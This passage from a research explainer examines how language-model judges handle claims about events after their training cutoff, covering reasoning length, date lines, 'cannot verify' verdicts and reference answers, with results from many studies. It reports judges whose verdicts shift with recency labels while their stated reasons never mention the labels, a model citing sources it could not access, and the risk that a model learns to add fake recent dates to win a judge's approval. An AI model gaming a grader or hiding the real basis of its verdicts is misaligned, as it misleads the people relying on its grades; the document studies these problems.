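| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

Several models improved substantially, though some of GPT-5's gain on FRAMES came from attempting more questions, since it had declined to answer 75% of them at its minimum setting. The results for the two Qwen models fit the theory well. They improved on FRAMES, where thinking can combine facts they hold, but not on SimpleQA, where they probably lack most of the facts.

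Beyond this first step, extra thinking did little for accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much thinking. GPT-5 gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but this was because the lower limit often cut their reasoning off. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

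Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. The extra reasoning made it answer more often without giving it the facts it lacked.

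#### A guess that hardened into an answer

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning suggests how this happens. One FRAMES question asked for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and the villain is Handsome Jack. At low effort, the model considered a few games and replied that it didn't know.

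At high effort, the model started from the false premise that *Wonderlands* was unreleased and due in 2024. It counted back ten years to 2014, settled on a different game, and wrongly named the villain as "The Ark". It mentioned that *Borderlands 2* had come out ten years before a 2022 release, but dismissed the idea. It also cited Wikipedia and a fan wiki, although it had access to neither. The game had been out for about two years when the model's declared training period ended, so its release wasn't a post-cutoff fact. But a judge that starts from the premise that a recent product doesn't exist yet could build a long argument on it in the same way.

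Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias here, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They found that on SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared on average 46% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort, and that the model then repeated that answer more often when it reasoned for longer. The repetition and the invented sources are better evidence of this bias than the percentages, because longer reasoning would lower the percentage even if the model settled on its guess after the same number of tokens. For example, an answer that appears after 138 tokens is 46% of the way through a text of 300 tokens but only 5% of the way through one of 3,000.

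#### The same model with and without search

The clearest test of the theory used GPT-5-mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. One question is to name a 1980s animated film that is the subject of a 2023 article, and the only clue to the article's author is that they share a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

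Zhao and colleagues call the first situation compute-limited, because the model can reach the information and more work helps to extract it. They call the second information-limited. The contrast strongly supports the third premise in the argument about judges, since the model and the questions were the same and only the model's access to outside information differed.

#### From answering to judging

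All these experiments had models answer questions rather than grade answers, and most of the questions were about events before the models' cutoffs. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how models judge answers. It had 15 models rate political claims on the six-step scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that there was not enough information.

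Ordinary models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1 (out of 1) when relying on their own knowledge, and models built for reasoning did little better. The comparisons used separate models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so thinking time may not be the only difference between them. The claims also dated from 2007 to 2024, so many predate the models' cutoffs. On those claims, a model may have lacked the details or applied PolitiFact's scale differently, so low scores alone don't show that its knowledge was out of date.

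Researchers could test this directly by giving one judge a mix of true and invented claims about the period after its cutoff, varying only how long it thinks, and reporting how often it accepts each kind. If the argument is right, longer thinking may raise or lower both rates, but it should widen the gap between them only as far as the claims' wording and the judge's older knowledge help it tell true claims from invented ones.

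### Why reasoning still makes better judges

Other research has found that judges do benefit from reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They showed each pair in both orders and ran each judge with its thinking mode on and off. For the largest judge, with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

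| Type of question | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult conversation | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Average accuracy rose by about 10 points, with less than twice the computation in most categories. Giving the judge seven worked examples instead raised average accuracy by less than half as much and used about eight times as much computation as the basic prompt.

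Thinking also made the judge less likely to change its verdict for irrelevant reasons. Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer with extra words, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, mentioned that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, or swapped the order of the answers. Thinking raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 74% to 83% when the worse answer was padded, and from 83% to 91% when the order was swapped.

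These findings are compatible with the data-processing limit because the judge usually has the information it needs for these tasks. To compare two solutions to a maths problem, it can work through the problem itself, using the text provided and mathematics learned in training. Without thinking, it may pick whichever solution looks better. So thinking helps most on reasoning and difficult conversation, and least on ordinary conversation, where the judge was already right almost every time. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, most of these tasks are compute-limited.

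Even on RewardBench, thinking did not make up for what a judge lacked. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the better answer in less than half of the difficult conversations and safety questions, with or without thinking.

Reasoning will therefore probably make a judge of recent facts less sensitive to the length and order of the answers, and the judge will calculate ages and dates more reliably when it is given today's date. But if its training data didn't include Claude Sonnet 4, it still has to decide whether the unfamiliar name is new or made up. Greater consistency doesn't help there, because a judge that consistently treats unfamiliar names as made up will reject the correct answer every time. A developer who saw the improvement on RewardBench could easily expect the same improvement on news questions, which RewardBench doesn't test.

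## Telling the judge what day it is

Thinking longer doesn't give a judge new information about recent events. The easiest way to provide some is to add a sentence or two of dated context to its prompt. There are four kinds of such context, and they don't all help with the same errors.

Take a judge whose training data ends in January 2025. On 1 June 2025, it grades the answer "Claude Sonnet 4" to a question about Anthropic's newest Sonnet model. Here is a sample of each kind of context:

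| Context | Sample wording | Errors it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | "Today's date is 1 June 2025." | Wrong ages and expiry dates; real events that seem to lie in the future |
| Date and cutoff | "Today's date is 1 June 2025. Your training data ends in January 2025." | The same, plus too much trust in facts that may have changed |
| Instruction about unfamiliar claims | "If you don't recognise a claim about the period after January 2025, treat it as unverified, not as false." | New things mistaken for inventions |
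| List of recent facts | "On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, its newest Sonnet model. This list is incomplete." | New and superseded facts that the list covers |

Giving the judge only the date helps it less with claims about Claude Sonnet 4 than with ages and expiry dates, because the judge may be wrong about its own cutoff and so about how much it has missed. Stating the cutoff as well removes that doubt. Of the four, only the list contains the answer, while the instruction about unfamiliar claims adds no facts and only changes what the judge does when it doesn't know.

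Developers also have to decide which cutoff to state. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents look for changes when they need to, gives each model its reported cutoff and tells it to search for anything after that date. For models without a reported cutoff, it uses January 2026, the latest date among the models tested. An early date is safer for a judge that can't search. If the stated cutoff is too late, the judge will rely on its training data for months that the data barely covers.

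### What Anthropic tells Claude

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat products contain several of these kinds of context. In *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, the Chinese page of prompts for that model, the July 2024 version included the current date and the date Claude's knowledge was last updated, August 2023. It also contained an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from the current date.

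Later prompts also include facts, such as the line in Claude 4.6's prompt saying that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that Claude would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because its training data covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reliable-knowledge cutoff was August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so missing data may not fully explain the problem. Older text about who was president may have outweighed the newer text.

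Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes the notice about the suspended models and instructions for using it. Claude should confirm the events matter-of-factly rather than deny them, and search for newer information if it can, since things may have changed (quoted by Willison). The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 names the newest models and the exact strings that programs use to call them (Anthropic's documentation).

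But these prompts apply only to Anthropic's website and apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that the updates don't apply to the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. Automated judges usually run through an API, so a judge built on Claude receives none of this information unless its developer writes it into the grading prompt.

### The evidence on plain date lines

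No published test appears to have judges grade the same recent facts with and without a date line while keeping everything else the same. Nor does any appear to do this for a date line combined with a training cutoff. The re-run of the census evaluation comes close, but its logged scores can't be used to separate the effect of the date from that of other changes.

Earlier results from models that answer questions are mixed. Telling models the date changed the year that most of them stated in van Adrichem and colleagues' test, but it generally didn't help with updated facts in Nakshatri and colleagues' test. Gemini 3 sometimes treated the date as fictional.

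The citation test by Kim and colleagues suggests that a date line could still prevent many errors. Without one, GPT-5.1 flagged 56% of real papers from 2024 as fake, and 99% of those from 2025. It also flagged all 21 invented references with a future year. In a separate check on 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025, it could not name any paper's authors, so better memory of the 2024 papers doesn't obviously explain the gap. The model may have treated 2025 as the future. If so, giving it the date would let it keep rejecting papers dated in the real future without rejecting last year's, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

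A date line can also affect verdicts that have nothing to do with dates. When Zahran and colleagues moved the date in the answering model's prompt by a single day, a median of 4.3% of test items switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches cancelled out, and accuracy typically moved by only about two percentage points even between dates further apart. The researchers recommend fixing the date and recording it with the results. For a judge of current facts, this should be the date on which the answers are supposed to be true. It shouldn't be left to the model's template, since Llama 3.1's, for example, doesn't read the computer's clock.

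### The limit of a date line

Like longer thinking, a date line can make a judge accept more or fewer unfamiliar claims, but it can't help the judge tell true claims from invented ones, because the date is the same for both. Suppose a judge receives 100 answers about events after its cutoff, 80 true and 20 invented, and has no way to tell them apart. It makes 80 errors if it rejects them all and 20 if it accepts them all. A date line can shift the number of errors within this range, but can't bring it below 20.

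Judges differ widely in how often they reject real papers to begin with. In the check on 150 real papers, GPT-5.1 flagged 92% as fake, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it could not name. A date line could therefore help a judge like GPT-5.1 much more, but it would do harm if most of the unfamiliar claims were invented.

The limit applies only when a judge can't tell true answers from invented ones. It doesn't apply to an invented event dated next year, because a judge that knows the date can reject it. Claude Opus 4.7 also caught 72% of the invented references from 2024 and later, some of which contained similar clues.

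### A third verdict

A judge that can answer "cannot verify" doesn't have to guess. The table compares the options on the same 100 answers. In the last row, the judge has a correct list of recent facts that covers 60 of the 80 true answers.

| What the judge does | False rejections | False acceptances | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts half of each kind | 40 | 10 | 0 |
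| Accepts all | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Answers "cannot verify" to all | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts those on the list, "cannot verify" to the rest | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The third verdict avoids errors by reducing coverage, the share of answers the judge marks right or wrong. Because one in five of the answers is invented, using this verdict is better than accepting everything if a false acceptance is more than five times as bad as having to check an answer, by hand or with a search. The list makes checking more worthwhile, since half of the 40 answers left over are invented.

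In training, the reward assigned to each verdict also matters. If "cannot verify" carries no penalty, the answering model can learn to invent recent events.

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of such an instruction. They added a note to the citation-checking prompt, reminding the judge that its knowledge has a cutoff. The note told it to answer UNCERTAIN if a reference might be newer than its training data or if it could not confidently recall the paper. It did not state the cutoff or today's date. Four judges then checked 448 references from 2024 and later (300 real and 148 invented) and 150 references from 2021 to 2023:

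| Judge | Real recent papers flagged, without note | Real recent papers flagged, with note | Recent references left uncertain, with note | Older references left uncertain, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The percentages of flagged papers exclude uncertain verdicts, so the two zeros are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.1 gave a definite verdict on only about 25 of the 448 recent references, and Qwen3 on just one. GPT-5.1 also became uncertain about half of the older references, and Qwen3 about nearly all of them.

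At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were recent, GPT-5.1 would return about 430 verdicts and Qwen3 about 40. Gemini would return about 970, but it would still flag nearly half of the real recent papers it gave a verdict on.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge that became much more cautious about recent references without leaving many older ones undecided, and it would return about 870 verdicts. If it was uncertain equally often about real and invented references, it accepted about 46 of every 100 real recent papers, flagged 5 and left 49 undecided. Kim and colleagues count all the recent references as later than its cutoff, but by Anthropic's dates, many of the papers came out before its training data ended. The result therefore shows caution about papers that the training data covers thinly, as well as papers it can't contain.

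The note's wording may explain some of the blanket uncertainty, because it invited the judge to abstain on any paper it couldn't confidently recall, however old. An instruction limited to the period after a stated cutoff could make the judge abstain more selectively, especially on citations, which include a year. That combination of the second and third kinds of context remains untested.

Offering a third verdict seems to do little by itself. The judges could already answer UNCERTAIN without the note, but they did so for at most 3.3% of the older references. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in their test on internet standards, in which a register wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. They added a reply code for when the register conflicted with the evidence or the judge could not confirm that a document was current. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 documents,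 Gemma 4 26B for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude Opus 4.5 for none.

### Lists with gaps

The test on internet standards is also the best evidence of what happens when judges receive recent facts. Without the register's line about the cited document, the four judges caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations. With a correct line, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude caught all 48 and Gemma caught 47. The correct line also reduced false alarms about older documents that were still in force. Each judge had wrongly flagged between six and nine of 48 such documents without the line, but with it Claude flagged four and the other three flagged none.

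To see whether judges could be made to trust an incomplete register less, Shah and colleagues tried three changes to the wording for the 24 documents whose replacement was missing from it:

| Judge | Caught with no register | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
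| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

"No replacement recorded" was a true statement about the register, but the judges treated it as evidence that nothing had changed. They may make the same mistake with a list of recent facts that leaves out the one they need, so the list in a grading prompt should come with a warning that things may have changed since, like the one in Anthropic's notice. But with such a warning, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude raised about as many false alarms about documents still in force as they had without the register, so they seem to have largely gone back to ignoring the register.

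Two differences limit the comparison. The judges in this test saw a description of the newer document, which they could use when the register gave no information. A judge of recent news usually has no such description. The register line was also about the specific document cited, and judges might infer less from a gap in a general list.

### Answers labelled new and old

Telling judges to take new claims seriously could also make them overrate those claims. Two studies found that some judges already favour answers just because they carry a recent date.

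Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They told the judge that one text in each pair was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Then they swapped the labels and ran the judge again. Nothing else changed, so only the labels could change the verdict.

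GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 ELI5 pairs when that answer was labeled "new" and in 42 when it was labeled "old", so at least 30 verdicts depended on the label. The judges' stated reasons never mentioned the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the experiment to six judges. The table combines results from both studies. A shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when its label went from old to new.

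| Judge | Shift on explanations | Reasons mentioning the label | Shift on stories | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the label either. The two studies share three authors and report identical shifts for GPT-4o, so they are not independent. With only 100 pairs per test, the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

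The preference is somewhat reasonable for factual explanations. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, so a judge that treats the labels as accurate has some reason to use them. This reasoning doesn't apply to stories. The studies also can't show whether the judges favored the new label or penalized the old one, and a 75-year gap is far larger than the year or two that usually separates an outdated answer from a current one.

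*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found a related preference using an automated search for judges' biases. A language model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a suspected bias, and the bias counted as real if the judge then made more mistakes. One bias that met this test was "novelty bias", the tendency to treat new or unusual information as more important or accurate than familiar information.

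A date line probably wouldn't have the same direct effect as these labels, because it gives the judge one date for both answers, while the labels give each answer a different date. But it could have an indirect effect if the answers contain dates themselves. A judge told that it is December 2026 can see that "as of November 2026" is recent and "as of 2024" is not, and may prefer the first answer even if its date is made up. A model trained on the judge's verdicts could then learn to add a recent date to an old answer. The instruction to treat unfamiliar claims as unverified carries a similar risk in pairwise grading, because the judge may go from penalising unfamiliar claims to favouring them.

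## Giving the judge a current reference answer

A list of recent facts may leave out the one the judge needs. A reference answer avoids this problem because someone writes it for that specific question. If the reference for a question about Anthropic's newest Sonnet model is "Claude Sonnet 4", a judge whose training data doesn't mention that model only has to check whether the answer gives the same name.

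Comparing an answer with the reference still takes some knowledge. If the answer gives the model's full name, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, the judge has to recognise it as the model named in the reference. The judge also has to follow the reference when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training, and some judges often don't.

### Grading what the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

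The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when choosing the correct one of two answers:

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, own reference | Couldn't answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
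| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge graded less accurately on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. The expert reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so most of the loss came from not having the answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade.

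Asking the judge to write its own reference answer first didn't help on these questions. A judge with outdated knowledge would presumably write an outdated answer and then grade other answers against it.

The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement was 0.69 when they were given the experts' references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. Agreement fell to 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, and outdated references could do similar harm. So a newer model could draft the references if someone checks them. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

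A judge can often confirm the reference answer to a financial question by following its reasoning, but it has to accept a new fact about a recent event without being able to check it.

A reference also doesn't make a weak judge reliable. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B graded 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. Even with the answer key, it accepted 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the correct ones. Because most of the answers were wrong, these errors raised the reported accuracy from 20.4% to 32.5%.

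References work best when a question has one correct answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast decision models as replacements for larger judges. With references, 11 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. But on a test of following precise instructions, where many different answers are acceptable, one of the models was right only 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found the same pattern when judges looked for errors in sentences that could be worded in many acceptable ways. Giving them a reference along with the source article raised the share of correct sentences they wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%.

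Most questions about recent facts have one correct answer, but that answer can often be worded in several acceptable ways. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given reference answers wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

### Too generous and too harsh

Without references, judges often make the opposite mistake from BugBot's and pass wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this tendency in judges tested in three languages. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human graders. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges also came from accepting wrong answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via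 Latent Information* (2025) suggests this happens because most responses look strong when a judge sees them on their own.

This seems to conflict with the way judges call real papers fake and steadily reject true claims about recent events. The two cases probably differ in what evidence the judge has when it can't check an answer. A wrong solution to a maths problem is usually fluent, so if the judge can't find the mistake, nothing in the text gives it a reason to object. A new fact often does, because the answer contradicts something the judge learned, or contains an unfamiliar name or a date that seems to be in the future.

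If so, both tendencies help the outdated answer. It looks familiar, so a generous judge passes it, while the current answer arouses suspicion.

A judge can accept too many answers overall and still reject many correct ones about a particular subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges' verdicts to train small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At its default setting, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong, so Yue and Vance made their judges stricter until each accepted only 35%. The strict judges accepted 54–92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day states, but only 13–45% of those about former states such as Yugoslavia.

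The training questions included 12 former capitals that a Llama model knew, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of its answers. On questions not used in training, the trained Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. With the reference answers, the same judge didn't need the stricter setting, and the model it trained refused none.

Facts about former capitals are old, so the judge's training cutoff didn't cause this error. But a judge that marks correct answers about recent events as wrong could plausibly train a model to stop answering questions about them.

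### References that contradict the judge

A reference for a new fact may contradict what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with false ones to test how judges handle this conflict.

Each test item contains a question, its original reference, a false reference, and two answers, one written to match each reference. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaces it with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, in this case Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A "plausible swap" uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann, who was also a goalkeeper.

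The judge grades both answers against both references. Its instructions are to compare the answer with the reference, so it should pass "Jens Lehmann" when the reference is Jens Lehmann and fail "Gianluigi Buffon". The main measure is the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap, or RPAG:

- Accuracy with original references = (share of original answers passed + share of swapped answers failed) / 2
- Accuracy with swapped references = (share of swapped answers passed + share of original answers failed) / 2
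- RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

The researchers drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (based on Natural Questions), PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure entities, and SciQ, which covers school science. They added 452 from the August 2025 edition of FreshQA, a benchmark whose maintainers update its answers. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows six of them on FreshQA:

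| Judge | RPAG, random swap | Matching answers failed, random | Contradicting answers passed, random | RPAG, plausible swap | Matching answers failed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 65.4% | 6.0% | 8.4 | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.8 | 46.8% | 6.4% | 4.4 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.3 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.2 | 42.8% | 16.6% | 1.4 | 1.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.4 | 49.2% | 11.3% | 1.7 | 1.5% |
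| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 3.8 | 2.2% | 11.1% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The gap understates GPT-4o's problem because it averages two kinds of cases. GPT-4o nearly always marked answers wrong when they contradicted the false reference, as it should. But it also marked wrong two-thirds of the answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. If judges treated new facts this way, they would reject current answers even when given a current reference answer.

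Larger models didn't reliably do better. Qwen-3-30B had a bigger gap on FreshQA's random swaps than the 4-billion-parameter version (28.4 against 23.2).

#### How belief affects the verdict

The gaps were largest on SciQ, where GPT-4o lost 48.7 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 59.8 with random swaps. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judges' strong knowledge of stable scientific facts. Judges were also less likely to follow a swapped reference when it named a famous person, such as "Elizabeth II", than an obscure one, such as "Izumi Iimura", probably because their knowledge of the queen was enough to rule her out.

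FreshQA labels its questions by how quickly the answer changes, and judges deferred to the false reference more readily when it changes fast. The researchers suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about such facts. The form of the questions may also contribute. The researchers use this to explain the small gaps on PopQA, where most questions begin with "who" and still make sense when another name replaces the right one.

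Both results are encouraging for the use of current references. Staleness errors mostly concern facts that change, and a new chief executive's name is often unfamiliar to the judge. The judge might be less likely to accept a reference that puts a famous person in an unexpected job.

In another test, Lee and colleagues used the judges' own wrong answers, those that differed from the original reference, as the swapped references. The gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished. They conclude that judges can follow the grading instructions but go wrong when the reference contradicts their knowledge.

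Contradiction is only part of the explanation. In this test, the original reference contradicts the judge. If contradiction alone made judges ignore a reference, they would have graded worse with the original references. Instead, they followed both references about equally well. Something else about the false references must also have made judges reject them.

### Are new facts like false ones?

On FreshQA, GPT-4o's own answers disagreed with the original references on 200 of the 452 questions, in many cases probably because the facts had changed since its training. But when the prompt included those references, GPT-4o passed about 97% of the answers that matched them, failing only 14. Even if all 14 were among the 200 disagreements, it passed 186 of those 200, or 93%.

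GPT-4o accepted at least 93% of answers that matched the reference when the reference was true but differed from GPT-4o's own answer, 80% when the reference was false but plausible, and 35% when it was false and random. GPT-5's own answers disagreed with 115 of the original references, and it accepted every answer that matched a false but plausible reference.

Some of those disagreements may have come from differences in wording or in how the judge read the question, and others from weak guesses that the judge gave up easily. Still, this is the paper's closest evidence on how an outdated judge handles a current reference, and it suggests random swaps greatly exaggerate the danger.

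Question-answering experiments support the same conclusion. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models short news-style passages about events before and after their training cutoffs. Some passages supported the correct answer, and others a false one. The prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. When the passage supported a false answer, GPT-5.1 adopted it for 42.7% of events before its cutoff and 92.0% of events after. When the passage supported the correct answer, GPT-5.1 gave that answer for 86.9% of events after its cutoff.

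The model therefore treated true and false reports of unfamiliar events much alike, as expected if it couldn't tell them apart. A false reference about an event after the cutoff could probably stand in well for a true one. But the false references in the grading experiment had to conflict with what the judges knew. For the plausible swaps, the researchers kept only references that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

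Superseded facts fall in between. The judge learned the name of the former chief executive and may be confident in it, so a reference that names the successor contradicts what it learned. But the successor is usually a plausible answer, so the plausible swaps are the better comparison. On those, most of the judges in the table marked few answers wrong when they matched the reference, although GPT-4o still marked a fifth of them wrong.

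True references can also look absurd. The claim that American forces had captured Venezuela's president might seem implausible to a judge trained in 2024. The judge might then treat a reference containing that claim much as GPT-4o treated the random swaps.

In ordinary use, judges seem to override references only occasionally. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand and found one error, though 30 cases are too few to estimate a rate. In that case, the judge ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer that addressed a different reading of an ambiguous question.

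### Reasoning and instructions

Longer thinking can't supply a missing fact, but the reference puts the fact in the prompt, so reasoning might help the judge use it. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap with each:

| Prompt | FreshQA, plausible | FreshQA, random | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.4 | 32.8 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
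| Instruction to use only the reference | 7.4 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 9.2 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.1 | 35.0 | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 1.9 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 |

Reasoning step by step nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on FreshQA and narrowed it on the other datasets. With random swaps, it widened the gap on every dataset except PopQA.

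A likely reason is that reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to notice both what the task requires and what is wrong with the reference. When the reference is absurd, the judge can end up correcting it instead of following the task. In one example, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge noted in its reasoning that the answer matched the reference but that both were wrong, since the enemy is Shere Khan, and it failed the answer. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the judge openly overrode the reference in all of them.

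The explicit instruction told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must not use outside knowledge. This helped on every dataset but left a gap of 21.5 points on FreshQA's random swaps.

Models trained to reason did much better than GPT-4o did when prompted to reason. On FreshQA's random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B marked 2% of matching answers wrong, while the ordinary version marked 49% wrong. The two versions were trained differently, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

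Reasoning can also replace one error with another. On SciQ's random swaps, the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model failed 82% of the answers that matched the false reference and passed 9% of the original answers, which contradicted it. The thinking version failed 7% of the matching answers but passed 76% of the contradicting ones. It seems to have accepted both the reference's answer and the one it had learned in training. On FreshQA, the thinking version passed 23% of the contradicting answers. Such a judge would seldom fail a current answer when it had a current reference, but it might pass many outdated ones.

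### The warning about GPT-5.2

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-4o reference answers and had it grade 50 answers to questions about short passages. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. If about half of the answers deserved to pass, GPT-4o would have disagreed with the humans on about five of the 50, and the humans with each other on two or three, so the difference could be due to chance.

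In one of those cases, the question was whether people can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". A passage recommended treating it at home with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave a failing grade to an answer that repeated this advice, because the advice was dangerous. The judge didn't follow the reference, but many developers would want it to object to such advice.

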